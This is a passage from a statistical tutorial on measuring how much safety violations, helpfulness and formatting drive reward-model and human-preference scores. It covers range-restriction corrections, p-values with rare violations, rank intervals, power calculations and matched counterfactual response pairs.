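2. Divide by 0.69 to remove the effect of errors in the performance ratings, giving 0.38.
3. Divide by 0.76, the square root of 0.57, to remove the effect of errors in employees' test scores, giving 0.50.
4. Apply Thorndike's formula using the range of real ability, which had shrunk to 56% of its original standard deviation, instead of the range of scores, which had shrunk to 67%. This gives 0.73.
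5. Multiply by 0.90 to put the test's ordinary measurement error back, giving 0.66.

An earlier analysis of the same data, which treated the restriction as direct, had arrived at 0.54.

Safety labels have the same problem, because safety training reduces a chatbot's violations but doesn't make raters more accurate. Suppose a rater catches every violation and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses. If 10% of a chatbot's responses contain violations, about 96% of the flagged responses are real violations. If training cuts the violation rate to 0.5%, only about half of the flagged responses are real violations.

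In the worked example, these false flags would create as many differing pairs as the real violations do. The measured $d$ rises to 2%, and the estimated effect per violation shrinks from −3 to −1.5. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and correcting for range doesn't undo it. The correlation is now 0.13 and $U$ for a target of $d$ = 50% is 5, so Thorndike's formula gives an R² of 0.31. In the target population, real violations would greatly outnumber false flags, so a rater with the same error rate would find an R² of about 0.64.

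Correcting in the order that Hunter and colleagues recommend repairs the score. The analyst first divides 0.134 by the square root of 0.5, the share of flagged pairs that are real violations, which restores the correlation of 0.19. Thorndike's formula, with the real $U$ of 7.07, then gives 0.81. The share of real violations has to come from a manual check of flagged pairs, and an estimate from only ten pairs will be very uncertain.

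Missed violations distort the coefficient less. If a rater overlooks half of the violations at random, the remaining flags are all correct, so the coefficient stays at −3 and only the measured $d$ falls. The coefficient would change if the rater mainly overlooked subtle violations and the reward model penalised those less.

These errors also affect rankings. *The Accuracy of Dominance Analysis as a Metric to Assess Relative Importance* (Braun, Converse and Oswald, 2019) simulates sampling error and unreliable measurement together and finds that both make dominance analysis less accurate. The paper provides an R program that estimates the effect for a particular dataset.

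The correction for indirect restriction assumes that whatever the employer selected on is unrelated to performance once the predictor is taken into account. *Revisiting Case IV*, a critique of the method, points out that this assumption cannot be tested. The equivalent assumption for a chatbot is that safety training changes the reward only by removing violations. That is doubtful, because this training may also make responses more cautious or more heavily qualified, and a reward model may score those qualities too.

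### Correcting all the criteria together

Case II corrects one correlation, but dominance analysis uses the correlations among all the criteria and the reward. If the analyst corrected only safety's score, the scores would be 0.65 for safety, 0.46 for helpfulness and 0.24 for formatting. These add up to 1.35, but shares of R² can't add up to more than 1.

Alexander Aitken and Derrick Lawley developed the multivariate correction in the 1930s and 1940s. The analyst keeps the regression coefficients and the noise variance from the sample, but replaces all the criteria's variances and correlations at once with those of the target population. In the worked example, only the variance of the violation difference changes, from 0.01 to 0.50. Repeating the dominance analysis with that value gives the same scores as the earlier table for $d$ = 50%, with safety at 0.651 and a total of 0.90.

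Hunter and colleagues say that the information needed for the multivariate correction is rarely available outside military testing. An analyst of chatbot responses can get it more easily, by having raters score a set of responses from the target population on every criterion. If the analyst also has access to the reward model, they could use it to score those responses and would not need a correction. The multivariate method is more useful for human choices, which are expensive to collect again.

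Filtering responses on overall quality can lower the correlations among the criteria, so those correlations need particular care. Sackett and colleagues simulated two predictors that correlated at 0.50 and kept the half of the cases with the highest sum of the two. The correlation fell to 0.05. When the predictors were initially unrelated, it fell from 0 to −0.47. A case with a low score on one predictor is kept only if it scores very high on the other, so among the selected cases, strength on one tends to go with weakness on the other.

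They also report data on 1,787 students who had passed a Belgian entrance exam for medicine and dentistry. Among these students, scores on the science and cognitive ability tests correlated at only 0.13. The exam had combined these tests with others into one total. The multivariate correction, which uses that total, raised the correlation to 0.46, while the correction for direct restriction raised it only to 0.16.

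A quality filter could distort an analysis of safety in the same way. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's responses contain a violation, and helpfulness has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and no relationship to violations. A developer scores each response as helpfulness minus 3 points for a violation, and discards those that score below −1. Only 0.3% of the remaining responses contain a violation, and their average helpfulness is 2.4, compared with 0.3 for the others. An analyst who regressed the reward on violations alone would estimate a penalty of 0.9 points instead of 3, because the remaining violations are in unusually helpful responses. Adding helpfulness to the regression would recover the 3-point penalty. If the developer had filtered on the reward itself, including its noise, the regression would be biased even with helpfulness included.

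This distortion affects only some of the increases in R² that dominance analysis averages. Sackett and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind in hiring data. Interviews added 0.042 or 0.058 to R², depending on which estimate of the correlation between ability and interview scores they used.

### The dispute over overcorrection

For decades, psychologists routinely corrected for range restriction when they combined studies of hiring methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many of these corrections were far too large. They objected to the values of $U$ that researchers had used, not to the formulas.

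The standard deviation among applicants is usually available only from studies that tested applicants, where $U$ can be large. Most studies test current employees, whom the employer hired on some other basis. Researchers had calculated $U$ from the applicant studies and applied it to all the studies. For example, one analysis of 120 European studies of cognitive ability tests had values of $U$ for only 20, with an average of 1.61. Correcting with that average, and for errors in the performance ratings, raised the correlation with job performance from 0.29 to 0.62, even though 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

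Sackett and colleagues calculated that indirect selection usually has little effect on the range. If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants using another measure that correlates 0.50 with the test, the test's standard deviation falls only to 0.90 of its original value, so $U$ is 1.11. They recommended correcting only when there is a sound basis for estimating $U$. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) compares their estimates with those Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998.

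| Hiring method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, but for several methods the correction matters most. Structured interviews also moved to the top of the ranking.

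Oh and colleagues objected that this in effect assumes that studies of current employees have no range restriction. They cited older reviews in which studies of applicants and studies of employees gave similar correlations, and reported that employees' standard deviations on ability tests average about 70% of the unrestricted value, which corresponds to a $U$ of 1.43. They argued that missing information about restriction doesn't show that there was none. Sackett and colleagues answered in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they do support correction when researchers have the information it requires.

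*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and reports a correlation with job performance of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. It corrects only the applicant studies for range, so the 0.22 isn't evidence for or against that policy. But the uncorrected correlation is already well below the 0.26 in the older data that Hunter and colleagues used, so the choice of correction can't explain the whole decline.

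Much of the disagreement is about which population counts as unrestricted. The 1998 figure for cognitive ability relied on a $U$ of 1.5, from comparing the workers in each job with workers in all jobs pooled together. Later studies of the same test gave a $U$ of 1.06. Thorndike's formula would raise a correlation of 0.30 to 0.43 with the first value, but only to 0.32 with the second. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute part of the overcorrection to using national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. An employer chooses among applicants, who are usually more alike than the national workforce.

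### What is the unrestricted population for safety?

An analyst who corrects a safety score has to make the same choice, but with much larger values of $U$. The table applies Thorndike's formula to the worked example for several possible target populations. The shares are invented, but their range is plausible.

| Target population | Differing share $d$ | $U$ | Safety's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, current chatbot | 1% | 1 | 0.04 |
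| Ordinary prompts, a model without safety training | 5% | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial prompts, current chatbot | 25% | 5 | 0.48 |
| Pairs built so that one response always violates | 100% | 10 | 0.79 |

An analyst free to choose the population after seeing the scores could therefore report almost any importance for safety.

The choice of population should follow from the purpose of the analysis. If the aim is to explain the scores that a chatbot currently receives from ordinary users, the sample already is the population and the importance score needs no correction. If the aim is to predict how well the reward model would hold up against people who try to elicit harmful answers, the population is adversarial prompts, in the mix that the developer expects. For reinforcement learning, the population is the responses that the chatbot produces during training. Early in training, these may resemble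 the output of a model without safety training. If the reward model penalises violations effectively, violations become rarer as training continues and $d$ falls, so no single value of $U$ describes the whole process.

Populations can also differ in more than the frequency of violations. Responses to adversarial prompts may vary more in helpfulness, because some comply and others refuse, and compliance will often correlate with violations. Case II corrects only for the change in the safety criterion's range. The multivariate correction can account for the other changes if the analyst has ratings from the new population, but it still relies on penalties estimated in the old population.

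For hiring studies, Sackett and colleagues recommend a cautious approach when there is no good basis for choosing $U$. Applied here, it would leave safety's R² uncorrected at 0.04. That approach is reasonable for hiring, where they expect $U$ to be close to 1. For safety, $U$ could be 5 or more, so an uncorrected R² is a poor guide to results on adversarial prompts. It would be better to report the effect per violation and a range of corrected values, naming the target population for each.

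### Too few violations to correct

If no pair in the sample differs on safety, the restricted standard deviation is zero, so both $U$ and the correlation between violations and reward are undefined. If only a few pairs differ, the correction can be calculated, but the result can be almost useless because a large $U$ magnifies chance variation as well as real effects.

Suppose safety has no effect on a reward model's scores, and the analyst has 200 pairs, only two of which differ in safety. Chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.07. With a $U$ of 7.07, the formula raises this to 0.45, so safety would appear to explain 20% of the variance in the target population.

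The problem is just as serious when the penalty is real. The next table gives the range that would contain about 95% of estimates from a regression with safety as the only criterion if the penalty for a violation were 3 points.

| Pairs in the sample | Pairs that differ on safety | Observed correlation | Corrected R² at $d$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.05 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.86 |

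Even this is optimistic for the smaller sample, because it assumes the sample contains two differing pairs. If the true share of differing pairs is 1%, about 13% of samples of 200 pairs would contain none.

Hiring studies have the same difficulty with much smaller values of $U$. Pfaffel reports that corrected correlations have larger standard errors than uncorrected ones, and that some researchers question their accuracy when selection is extreme. *Accuracy of Range Restriction Correction with Multiple Imputation* (Pfaffel and Spiel, 2016) illustrates range restriction with a correlation that falls from 0.50 to 0.23 when an employer selects the top 40% of applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, selection alone should lower the correlation only to about 0.31, so the rest of the drop is presumably due to chance. Thorndike's formula would raise the 0.23 to about 0.39, which is still about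 0.11 below the original correlation.

Pfaffel and Spiel tested an alternative called multiple imputation, which treats the performance of rejected applicants as missing data. A program estimates the relationship between predictor and outcome from the people who were hired, fills in the missing outcomes several times with predictions plus random variation, and averages the results. An analyst could do the same for human preferences by rating pairs of responses to adversarial prompts and imputing the missing votes.

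In their simulations, this worked well for continuous outcomes, even with few applicants, as long as the employer didn't reject too many of them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the estimates were biased when the number of applicants was small or moderate and the employer hired only a small fraction. Votes between two responses are yes-or-no outcomes, and a sample with few violations corresponds to an employer who hires almost nobody. All of the program's information about the penalty comes from the same few informative pairs, no matter how many votes it fills in, and getting more of those pairs requires new data.

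## Reading p-values without taking them for importance

Many attribution analyses report a p-value for each criterion, but the criteria with the smallest p-values aren't necessarily the most important. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the criterion had no effect. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces a statement that the American Statistical Association published because researchers misread p-values so often. One of the statement's six principles is that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. P-values also depend on sample size, so a tiny effect can have a small p-value in a large enough sample, and a large effect can have a large p-value in a small one. For a rarely triggered safety criterion, the relevant sample is the set of examples that trigger it, which can be very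 small even when the dataset is huge.

### Two criteria in one audit

Suppose that, in an audit separate from the worked example, an analyst examines 10,000 pairs of responses in which people chose the better one. In 9,000 pairs, exactly one response has a certain formatting feature, and that response wins 51.5% of the time. In only 4 pairs, exactly one response violates the safety criterion, and that response loses all 4 times.

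The sign test is a simple way to get a p-value. It calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

| | Formatting feature | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ | 9,000 | 4 |
| Win rate | 51.5% with the feature | 100% for the safer response |
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| 95% interval for the win rate | 50.5% to 52.5% | 40% to 100% |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effect of formatting is significant and the effect of the violation is not. But raters preferred the response with the formatting feature in only 103 of every 200 comparisons, three more than expected by chance, while nobody in the audit ever preferred a response with a violation.

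With only four differing pairs, the violation could not have reached a p-value below 0.05. The most extreme possible result is that all four pairs favor the same side, which happens by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, just as with four coin tosses. The lowest possible p-value is 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six, so at least six differing pairs are needed to get below 0.05, however strongly people object to the violation.

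For larger samples, the p-value depends on a quantity called z, which has to exceed about 1.96 for p to fall below 0.05:

$$z \approx (2w-1)\sqrt{N d}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate, $N$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the share of pairs that differ. For formatting, z is 0.03 × √9,000, or 2.8. The p-value therefore depends on the effect size, the dataset size and the rate of violations, and nobody can recover any one of them from the p-value alone.

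The intervals in the table are more useful because they show that the effect of formatting is small and well measured, while the effect of the violation is almost unknown. People might reject nearly every violation or even slightly prefer violations. The statement warns that a fairly large p-value is not evidence that an effect is absent, so the analyst should report "four differing pairs, all won by the safer response" instead of "no significant effect".

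An analyst with access to a reward model's scores can learn more, because the scores record the size of each loss. With the worked example's penalty and noise, 4 differing pairs would give an estimate of about 3 points, with a standard error of 0.4 and a p-value far below 0.001.

### When every violation loses

Logistic regression can give a much worse estimate from the same 4 pairs. It estimates the penalty as the value that makes the observed choices most probable. A penalty of 3 points gives each loss a probability of 95%, and a penalty of 10 points raises that to 99.995%. A larger penalty always fits slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite.

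Statisticians call this separation. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* identifies strong effects and scarce information as the two main causes. Information can be scarce, for example, because one value of a yes-or-no predictor is rare. A severe penalty for a rare violation combines both causes.

Software usually stops at a large finite coefficient and then runs a Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error. Under separation, the standard error grows much faster than the coefficient. If the program stops at 20, the standard error is about 11,000 and the p-value is 0.999. More data doesn't help if violations keep losing. After 100 losses in 100 pairs, a program that stopped at 20 would still report a p-value of about 0.99.

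In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strength of NBA teams from 262 games early in the 2014–15 season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, and the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17. Without giving any warning, the software estimated the 76ers' strength as 19.24 below the Spurs', with a standard error of 844.97, so a Wald test showed no evidence that the teams differed.

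The likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem by comparing how probable the data are with and without the criterion. The probability of the 4 losses is 1/16 without the criterion and approaches 1 with it. Twice the logarithm of the ratio is 5.55, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0185.

The same 4 pairs have produced p-values of 0.999, 0.125 and 0.0185. The sign test's 0.125 is the right one, because four flips of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails one time in eight. The likelihood-ratio test's 0.0185 relies on a large-sample approximation, and 4 pairs are too few for it. With 10 losses in 10 pairs, the likelihood-ratio test gives 0.0002 and the sign test gives 0.002, so the choice between them matters less.

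The Wald test starts to go wrong before separation is complete. The next table shows its results for 20 differing pairs.

| Safer response's wins out of 20 | Coefficient | Standard error | Wald p-value | Sign test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 1.03 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| 20 | Infinite | Infinite | Near 1 | 0.000002 |

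Going from 18 wins to 19 strengthens the evidence against violations, but the Wald p-value rises. This is the Hauck–Donner effect, first described in 1977. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, warns that the phenomenon can make a large effect look nonsignificant, and that it does more damage when a program uses Wald tests to decide which variables to keep. Yee shows that it can't occur in a model with a single coefficient unless the odds are at least 11 to 1. In paired comparisons, the safer response would have to win at least about 92% of the time, which is likely for a criterion that people care about a great deal. Yee recommends the likelihood-ratio test when an analyst needs only a p-value.

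To estimate the penalty itself, analysts often use a method that David Firth published in 1993, which adds a term to the regression that pulls extreme estimates back towards equal odds. With one yes-or-no criterion and paired choices, this amounts to adding half a win and half a loss. The record of 4–0 becomes 4.5–0.5, which gives a penalty of 2.2 points and a win rate of 90% for the safer response. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the estimate is always finite in logistic regression, as long as no predictor is an exact combination of the others.

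A finite estimate can still be far too low. Four losses in 4 pairs always give an estimate of 2.2 points, whether the true penalty is 3 points or 10. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.1 to 5.5, so no sample of 4 pairs could produce an interval that included a true penalty of 6 points. Kosmidis and Firth point out that intervals based on this method always miss effects that are large enough. For sparse data, *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* recommends profile-likelihood intervals, which contain every value that a likelihood-ratio test would not reject. Here, that interval runs from about 0 to 7.1 points, which is still very wide but includes severe penalties.

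### Filters that remove rare criteria before the ranking

Some analysts drop criteria before ranking the rest. If the analyst in the audit kept only criteria with p-values below 0.05, the ranking would include formatting and omit the violation, and a reader might never learn that the analyst had tested it.

Other analyses filter out criteria that rarely apply. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) describes a method for summarising a preference dataset as a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite output". A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices in individual pairs. It then applies each principle to the other pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as not relevant. By default, the method discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

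In the audit, a principle against the violation would be relevant to only 0.04% of pairs, so the 10% rule would keep it out of the ranking. Even without that rule, it would score 4, while a principle favouring the formatting feature would score 270 (4,635 correct votes minus 4,365 incorrect ones). Leaving it out is reasonable because the method is meant to let a language model reproduce as many choices as possible from a short list, and a principle that applies to so few pairs can hardly contribute to that. But its absence from the list is no evidence that people tolerate violations.

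Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, developed a version that filters earlier, on a small subset of the data. It has separate rules for accuracy and coverage, the share of pairs where a principle applies. The accuracy rule applies only after a principle has cast a minimum number of votes, so a rare principle isn't rejected after one or two bad votes. The coverage rule rejects a principle for casting too few votes, even if all of them were correct. The new version also rewrites mediocre principles, and it raised the share of choices that a language model could reproduce from 64.5% to 65.5%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that coverage and accuracy are incomplete measures of a principle's quality.

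A prevalence cutoff can also remove criteria that have enough data to measure well. When Movva and colleagues compared preferences across datasets, they labelled 10,000 pairs from each and left out features with a prevalence below 5%. A feature with 4% prevalence would still differ in 400 pairs, enough to estimate its win rate to within about 5 percentage points. A minimum number of differing pairs would be a better rule than a minimum percentage, since precision depends on the number.

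Correcting for multiple tests makes significance even harder to reach. Revel and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 19 criteria, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0026, and a violation that always loses would need 10 differing pairs to pass a sign test instead of 6. They marked the significant coefficients with solid dots in a chart. This does less harm than deleting the others, because readers can still see a large but uncertain estimate.

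Wasserstein and Lazar also warn that p-values become essentially uninterpretable if researchers run many analyses and report only those that pass a threshold. An analyst who has to shorten a list of criteria should therefore name the dropped criteria and give the number of differing pairs for each.

### Significant effects that hardly matter

Very large datasets cause the opposite error. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs), a feature that differed in every pair would be significant at a win rate of 50.25%, which is an advantage of 0.01 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. A reader who sorted criteria by p-value could rank such a feature above a violation that people rejected five times out of five.

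A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, even when the effect is worth knowing about. Chen and colleagues tested whether five features that the PRISM survey had not asked about, including length and refusal language, helped predict people's ratings. The test statistic was 612 (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰). Adding these features to a regression on the other seven raised R² from 0.226 to 0.256. The features clearly predict ratings, and length has a substantial effect, but with nearly 30,000 responses, a much smaller improvement would also have been highly significant.

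### Intervals for effects and ranks

Any report should first give an interval for the effect per violation, because it shows both the size of the effect and how precisely the data measure it. The analyst can report an exact interval for the win rate when the data are choices, as in the audit, and the regression coefficient with its interval when they are scores.

Ranks need intervals too, and the usual way to get them is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 10,000 pairs at random with replacement from a dataset of 10,000, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all, then ranks the criteria again using that sample. After doing this 1,000 times or more, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each criterion's ranks.

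When two features have close scores, it is often unclear which ranks higher. On LMArena, Markdown formatting scored 0.0162 and refusals 0.0154 on the earlier index that combines prevalence with the squared change in win rate. In a sample of 10,000 pairs with the same prevalences and changes in win rate, refusals would rank higher in about 40% of resamples. If only these two features were ranked, the 95% interval for each one's rank would run from first to second, so an analyst should not report that either ranks higher.

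If the same person or prompt contributes many pairs, the analyst should resample people or prompts, since resampling pairs would make the intervals too narrow. In one check, Chen and colleagues resampled participants 200 times and rebuilt their measures of each quality every time, so that the interval also reflected uncertainty in the measures.

The bootstrap fails for the violation in the audit because the safer response won all 4 differing pairs. Every resample that contains any of them has a win rate of 100%, so the bootstrap interval would run from 100% to 100%. This would falsely suggest certainty, since the exact interval runs from 40% to 100%. About 2% of resamples would contain no differing pair. With so few pairs, it is better to leave the criterion's rank blank and report the exact interval.

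Rank intervals also describe only the measure the analyst chose. In nearly every resample of the worked example, safety would rank third by variance share but first by effect per violation.

### Stating power in differing pairs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a rare criterion, the analyst should first calculate how many differing pairs are needed, then convert that number to a total sample size.

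| True win rate of the safer response | Differing pairs for 80% power | Total pairs at $d$ = 1% | Total pairs at $d$ = 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 900 | 22,500 |
| 90% | 12 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 75% | 30 | 3,000 | 75,000 |
| 60% | 200 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 51.5% | 8,700 | 870,000 | 22 million |

The figures are for a sign test with a threshold of 0.05. The last column uses the violation rate from the audit, where 10,000 pairs could not have produced a significant result for the violation. The totals are averages. At $d$ = 0.04%, 15,000 pairs contain six differing pairs on average, but an analyst would need almost 20,000 for an 80% chance of getting at least six.

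A dozen differing pairs are enough to detect a strong preference. If such pairs are rare in ordinary use, an analyst can get them with much less effort by collecting responses to prompts that invite violations than by tripling the dataset.

### Testing a claim of irrelevance

Someone who wants to claim that a safety criterion is irrelevant needs an equivalence test. The analyst first decides which effects would be too small to matter, for example any win rate between 45% and 55%. The data support irrelevance only if the whole 90% interval for the win rate lies inside that range. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.)

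In the audit, the formatting feature's 90% interval runs from 50.6% to 52.4%, so its effect is statistically significant but passes as negligible by this standard. The violation fails because its interval runs from 47% to 100%. It would have failed even if the 4 pairs had split evenly, because the interval would then have run from 10% to 90%.

Showing that a criterion is irrelevant takes far more data than detecting a strong effect. If people were indifferent to a violation, the analyst would need about 860 differing pairs for an 80% chance of passing this test, compared with 12 to detect a win rate of 90%. If only 1% of pairs differ ($d$ = 1%), getting 860 of them takes 86,000 pairs in total.

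Chen and colleagues counted cautious phrases in PRISM. The 90% interval for the effect of one standard deviation more of these phrases runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 rating points. Anyone who considers changes below 1 point negligible can conclude that the phrases hardly affect ratings within their usual range, but not that safety itself is unimportant.

The choice of unit can also decide the result. In the worked example, the violation difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the 3-point penalty becomes 0.3 points per standard deviation. An analyst who had declared anything below 0.5 points per standard deviation negligible would wrongly conclude that a severe penalty was irrelevant, and with 10,000 pairs the result would look very precise. For a rare violation, the analyst should define the negligible range in points per violation before seeing the data.

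## Measuring how the reward model responds to deliberate violations

A reward model assigns a score to any text, so an analyst with access to one can write responses that violate a safety criterion and see how far the score falls. The analyst doesn't have to search ordinary conversations for violations.

### Building matched pairs

The direct test has four steps:

1. Choose prompts where a response could plausibly commit the violation. A request for a pancake recipe can't test a rule against revealing someone's home address. The prompts should include harmless requests as well as requests that invite the violation.
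2. For each prompt, write two responses that differ only in the violation.
3. Score both responses and subtract the safe one's score from the other's.
4. Average these differences separately for each severity of violation and each type of prompt.

Testing deliberate violations takes few pairs. In the worked example, helpfulness and formatting would cancel out within each pair, leaving a difference of −3 points plus noise. With 25 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.16. An ordinary sample would need about 2,500 pairs to contain 25 that differ on safety.

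*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether models rank responses correctly by severity. When it draws on an existing safety dataset, it keeps only the pairs in which people preferred the safer response because it was safer, and drops those in which they preferred a response because it didn't refuse. Correct ranking is a useful minimum, but a reward model that subtracted 0.1 points for rudeness and 0.2 for bomb-making instructions would pass, so the analyst should report the size of the penalty at each severity.

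The test also needs a control, because almost any edit changes the score a little. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a suitable one, which changes the formatting, length or tone of the preferred response without changing its content, then measures how much that response's score lead over the rejected response changes and how often the lead disappears. If style edits typically move the score by 0.4 points and violations move it by 3, style can explain only a small part of the penalty.

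### Rewriting each response twice

Analysts usually use a language model to write the pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, uses one to make a response worse in a single respect with as few other changes as possible, and acknowledges that the results are imperfect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that such imperfections can make an effect appear where none exists, and offers a correction.

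In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review, switching its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, which would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither contains typos. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

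For a safety criterion, the analyst would take a response that commits a violation, have a language model remove the violation and then put it back, and compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the language model's accidental changes don't depend on whether it is removing or restoring the violation, and don't interact with the criterion in the reward.

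The assumption about direction is doubtful for safety. A language model that removes dangerous instructions may add an apology or advice to see a professional, then delete it when it restores the instructions. The two rewrites would then differ in caution as well as in the violation. Rating them for caution and helpfulness would at least let the analyst measure these differences. Many chatbots would also refuse to write the harmful version.

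Reber and colleagues also distinguish between the effects of removing an attribute from responses that have it and adding it to responses that lack it. The overall average weights each effect by the number of responses it applies to. If 0.5% of responses contain a violation, 99.5% of the weight goes to the effect of adding violations to responses that had none, often where no chatbot would commit one. The effect of removing real violations is usually more informative, so the analyst should report it separately.

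### Why an enriched sample changes R² but not the penalty

An enriched sample contains many more violations than ordinary use produces. This leaves the effect per violation unchanged if the regression equation is correct. Suppose that

$$\text{reward difference} = b \times \text{violation difference} + \text{other criteria} + \text{noise}$$

and that the noise averages zero at every value of the criteria. Adding pairs in which only one response commits a violation changes how many pairs have each violation difference, but not the average reward difference at each value once the other criteria are held fixed. The regression estimates $b$ from those averages, so it gets the same answer with more precision.

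R² does depend on the sample, and matched pairs are the extreme case. If the analyst randomises which response comes first, the violation difference has a variance of 1, while the helpfulness and formatting differences are always zero. In the worked example, safety then explains 9 / (9 + 0.66), or 93%, of the variance in reward. That figure depends on how the analyst built the sample. If the violating response always came first, the violation difference would never vary and safety would explain none of the variance, though the penalty would still be 3 points.

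The coefficient is reliable only if the analyst selects pairs by which criteria the responses meet, not by how the reward model scores them. People who collect attacks on a model naturally keep the ones that worked. In the worked example, the violating response scores higher in only about 2.7% of the pairs that differ on safety. An analyst who kept only those pairs would find that violations raised the score by an average of 0.6 points.

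The choice of test set matters even without such selection. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how much small changes to the input disrupt reward models' judgments. It finds fragile safety judgments on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, but for some models the combined effect is several times larger on RewardBench 2. Researchers who report a penalty should therefore also name the test set and the types of prompt in it.

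### Reweighting to ordinary use

An analyst who wants an everyday variance share from an enriched sample can weight each pair by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{share of such pairs in ordinary use}}{\text{share of such pairs in the enriched sample}}$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 enriched pairs differ on safety, compared with 1% in ordinary use. Each differing pair gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The weighted variance of the violation difference is then 0.01, and safety's variance share returns to 3.6% if the pairs otherwise resemble ordinary ones. Matched pairs alone aren't enough to recover this share, because they contain no ordinary variation in helpfulness or formatting.

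The enriched sample measures the penalty much more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.04 points compared with 0.26 for 1,000 ordinary pairs. An analyst still needs an ordinary sample to estimate the everyday frequency of differing pairs, and this estimate can be the main source of uncertainty. If the analyst finds 10 differing pairs in 1,000, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts safety's variance share between about 2% and 6%.

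When penalties vary, each kind of violation needs its own weight. In this invented example, the test set has 200 matched pairs of each kind.

| Kind of violation | Penalty | Share of ordinary pairs | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, harmless request | 1.0 | 0.70% | 0.007 |
| Mild, dangerous request | 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.0004 |
| Severe, harmless request | 6.0 | 0.10% | 0.036 |
| Severe, dangerous request | 4.0 | 0.05% | 0.008 |
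| All violations | – | 1.00% | 0.051 |

The average penalty is 2.9 points in the test set but 1.6 in ordinary use, where most violations are mild. Severe violations make up 15% of violations in ordinary use but produce 86% of the variance from violations. A regression with a single yes-or-no safety criterion would estimate the average penalty of 1.6 points and explain only about half of that variance.

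### Can extra helpfulness buy back a violation?

In the worked example, a response can make up for a violation by being three standard deviations more helpful. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises weighted sums because many small gains on other criteria can hide a critically low score on one. Some reward models may instead apply a veto, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a violation.

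A 3-point penalty and a veto are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. Even among pairs that differ on safety, only about one in 740 has a violating response that is at least three standard deviations more helpful than the other response. The analyst can test for a veto by writing four responses to each prompt, as in this example, where the more helpful versions are two standard deviations better.

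| Response | Score with a weighted sum | Score with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, less helpful | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, more helpful | 2 | 2 |
| Violation, less helpful | −3 | −5 |
| Violation, more helpful | −1 | −5 |

Extra helpfulness adds 2 points to any response under the weighted sum, but only to safe responses under the veto. An analyst can detect this interaction by adding the product of helpfulness and violation to the regression. Its coefficient would be 0 under the weighted sum and −1 under the veto, where it exactly cancels the reward for helpfulness. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average penalty takes about four times as many prompts.

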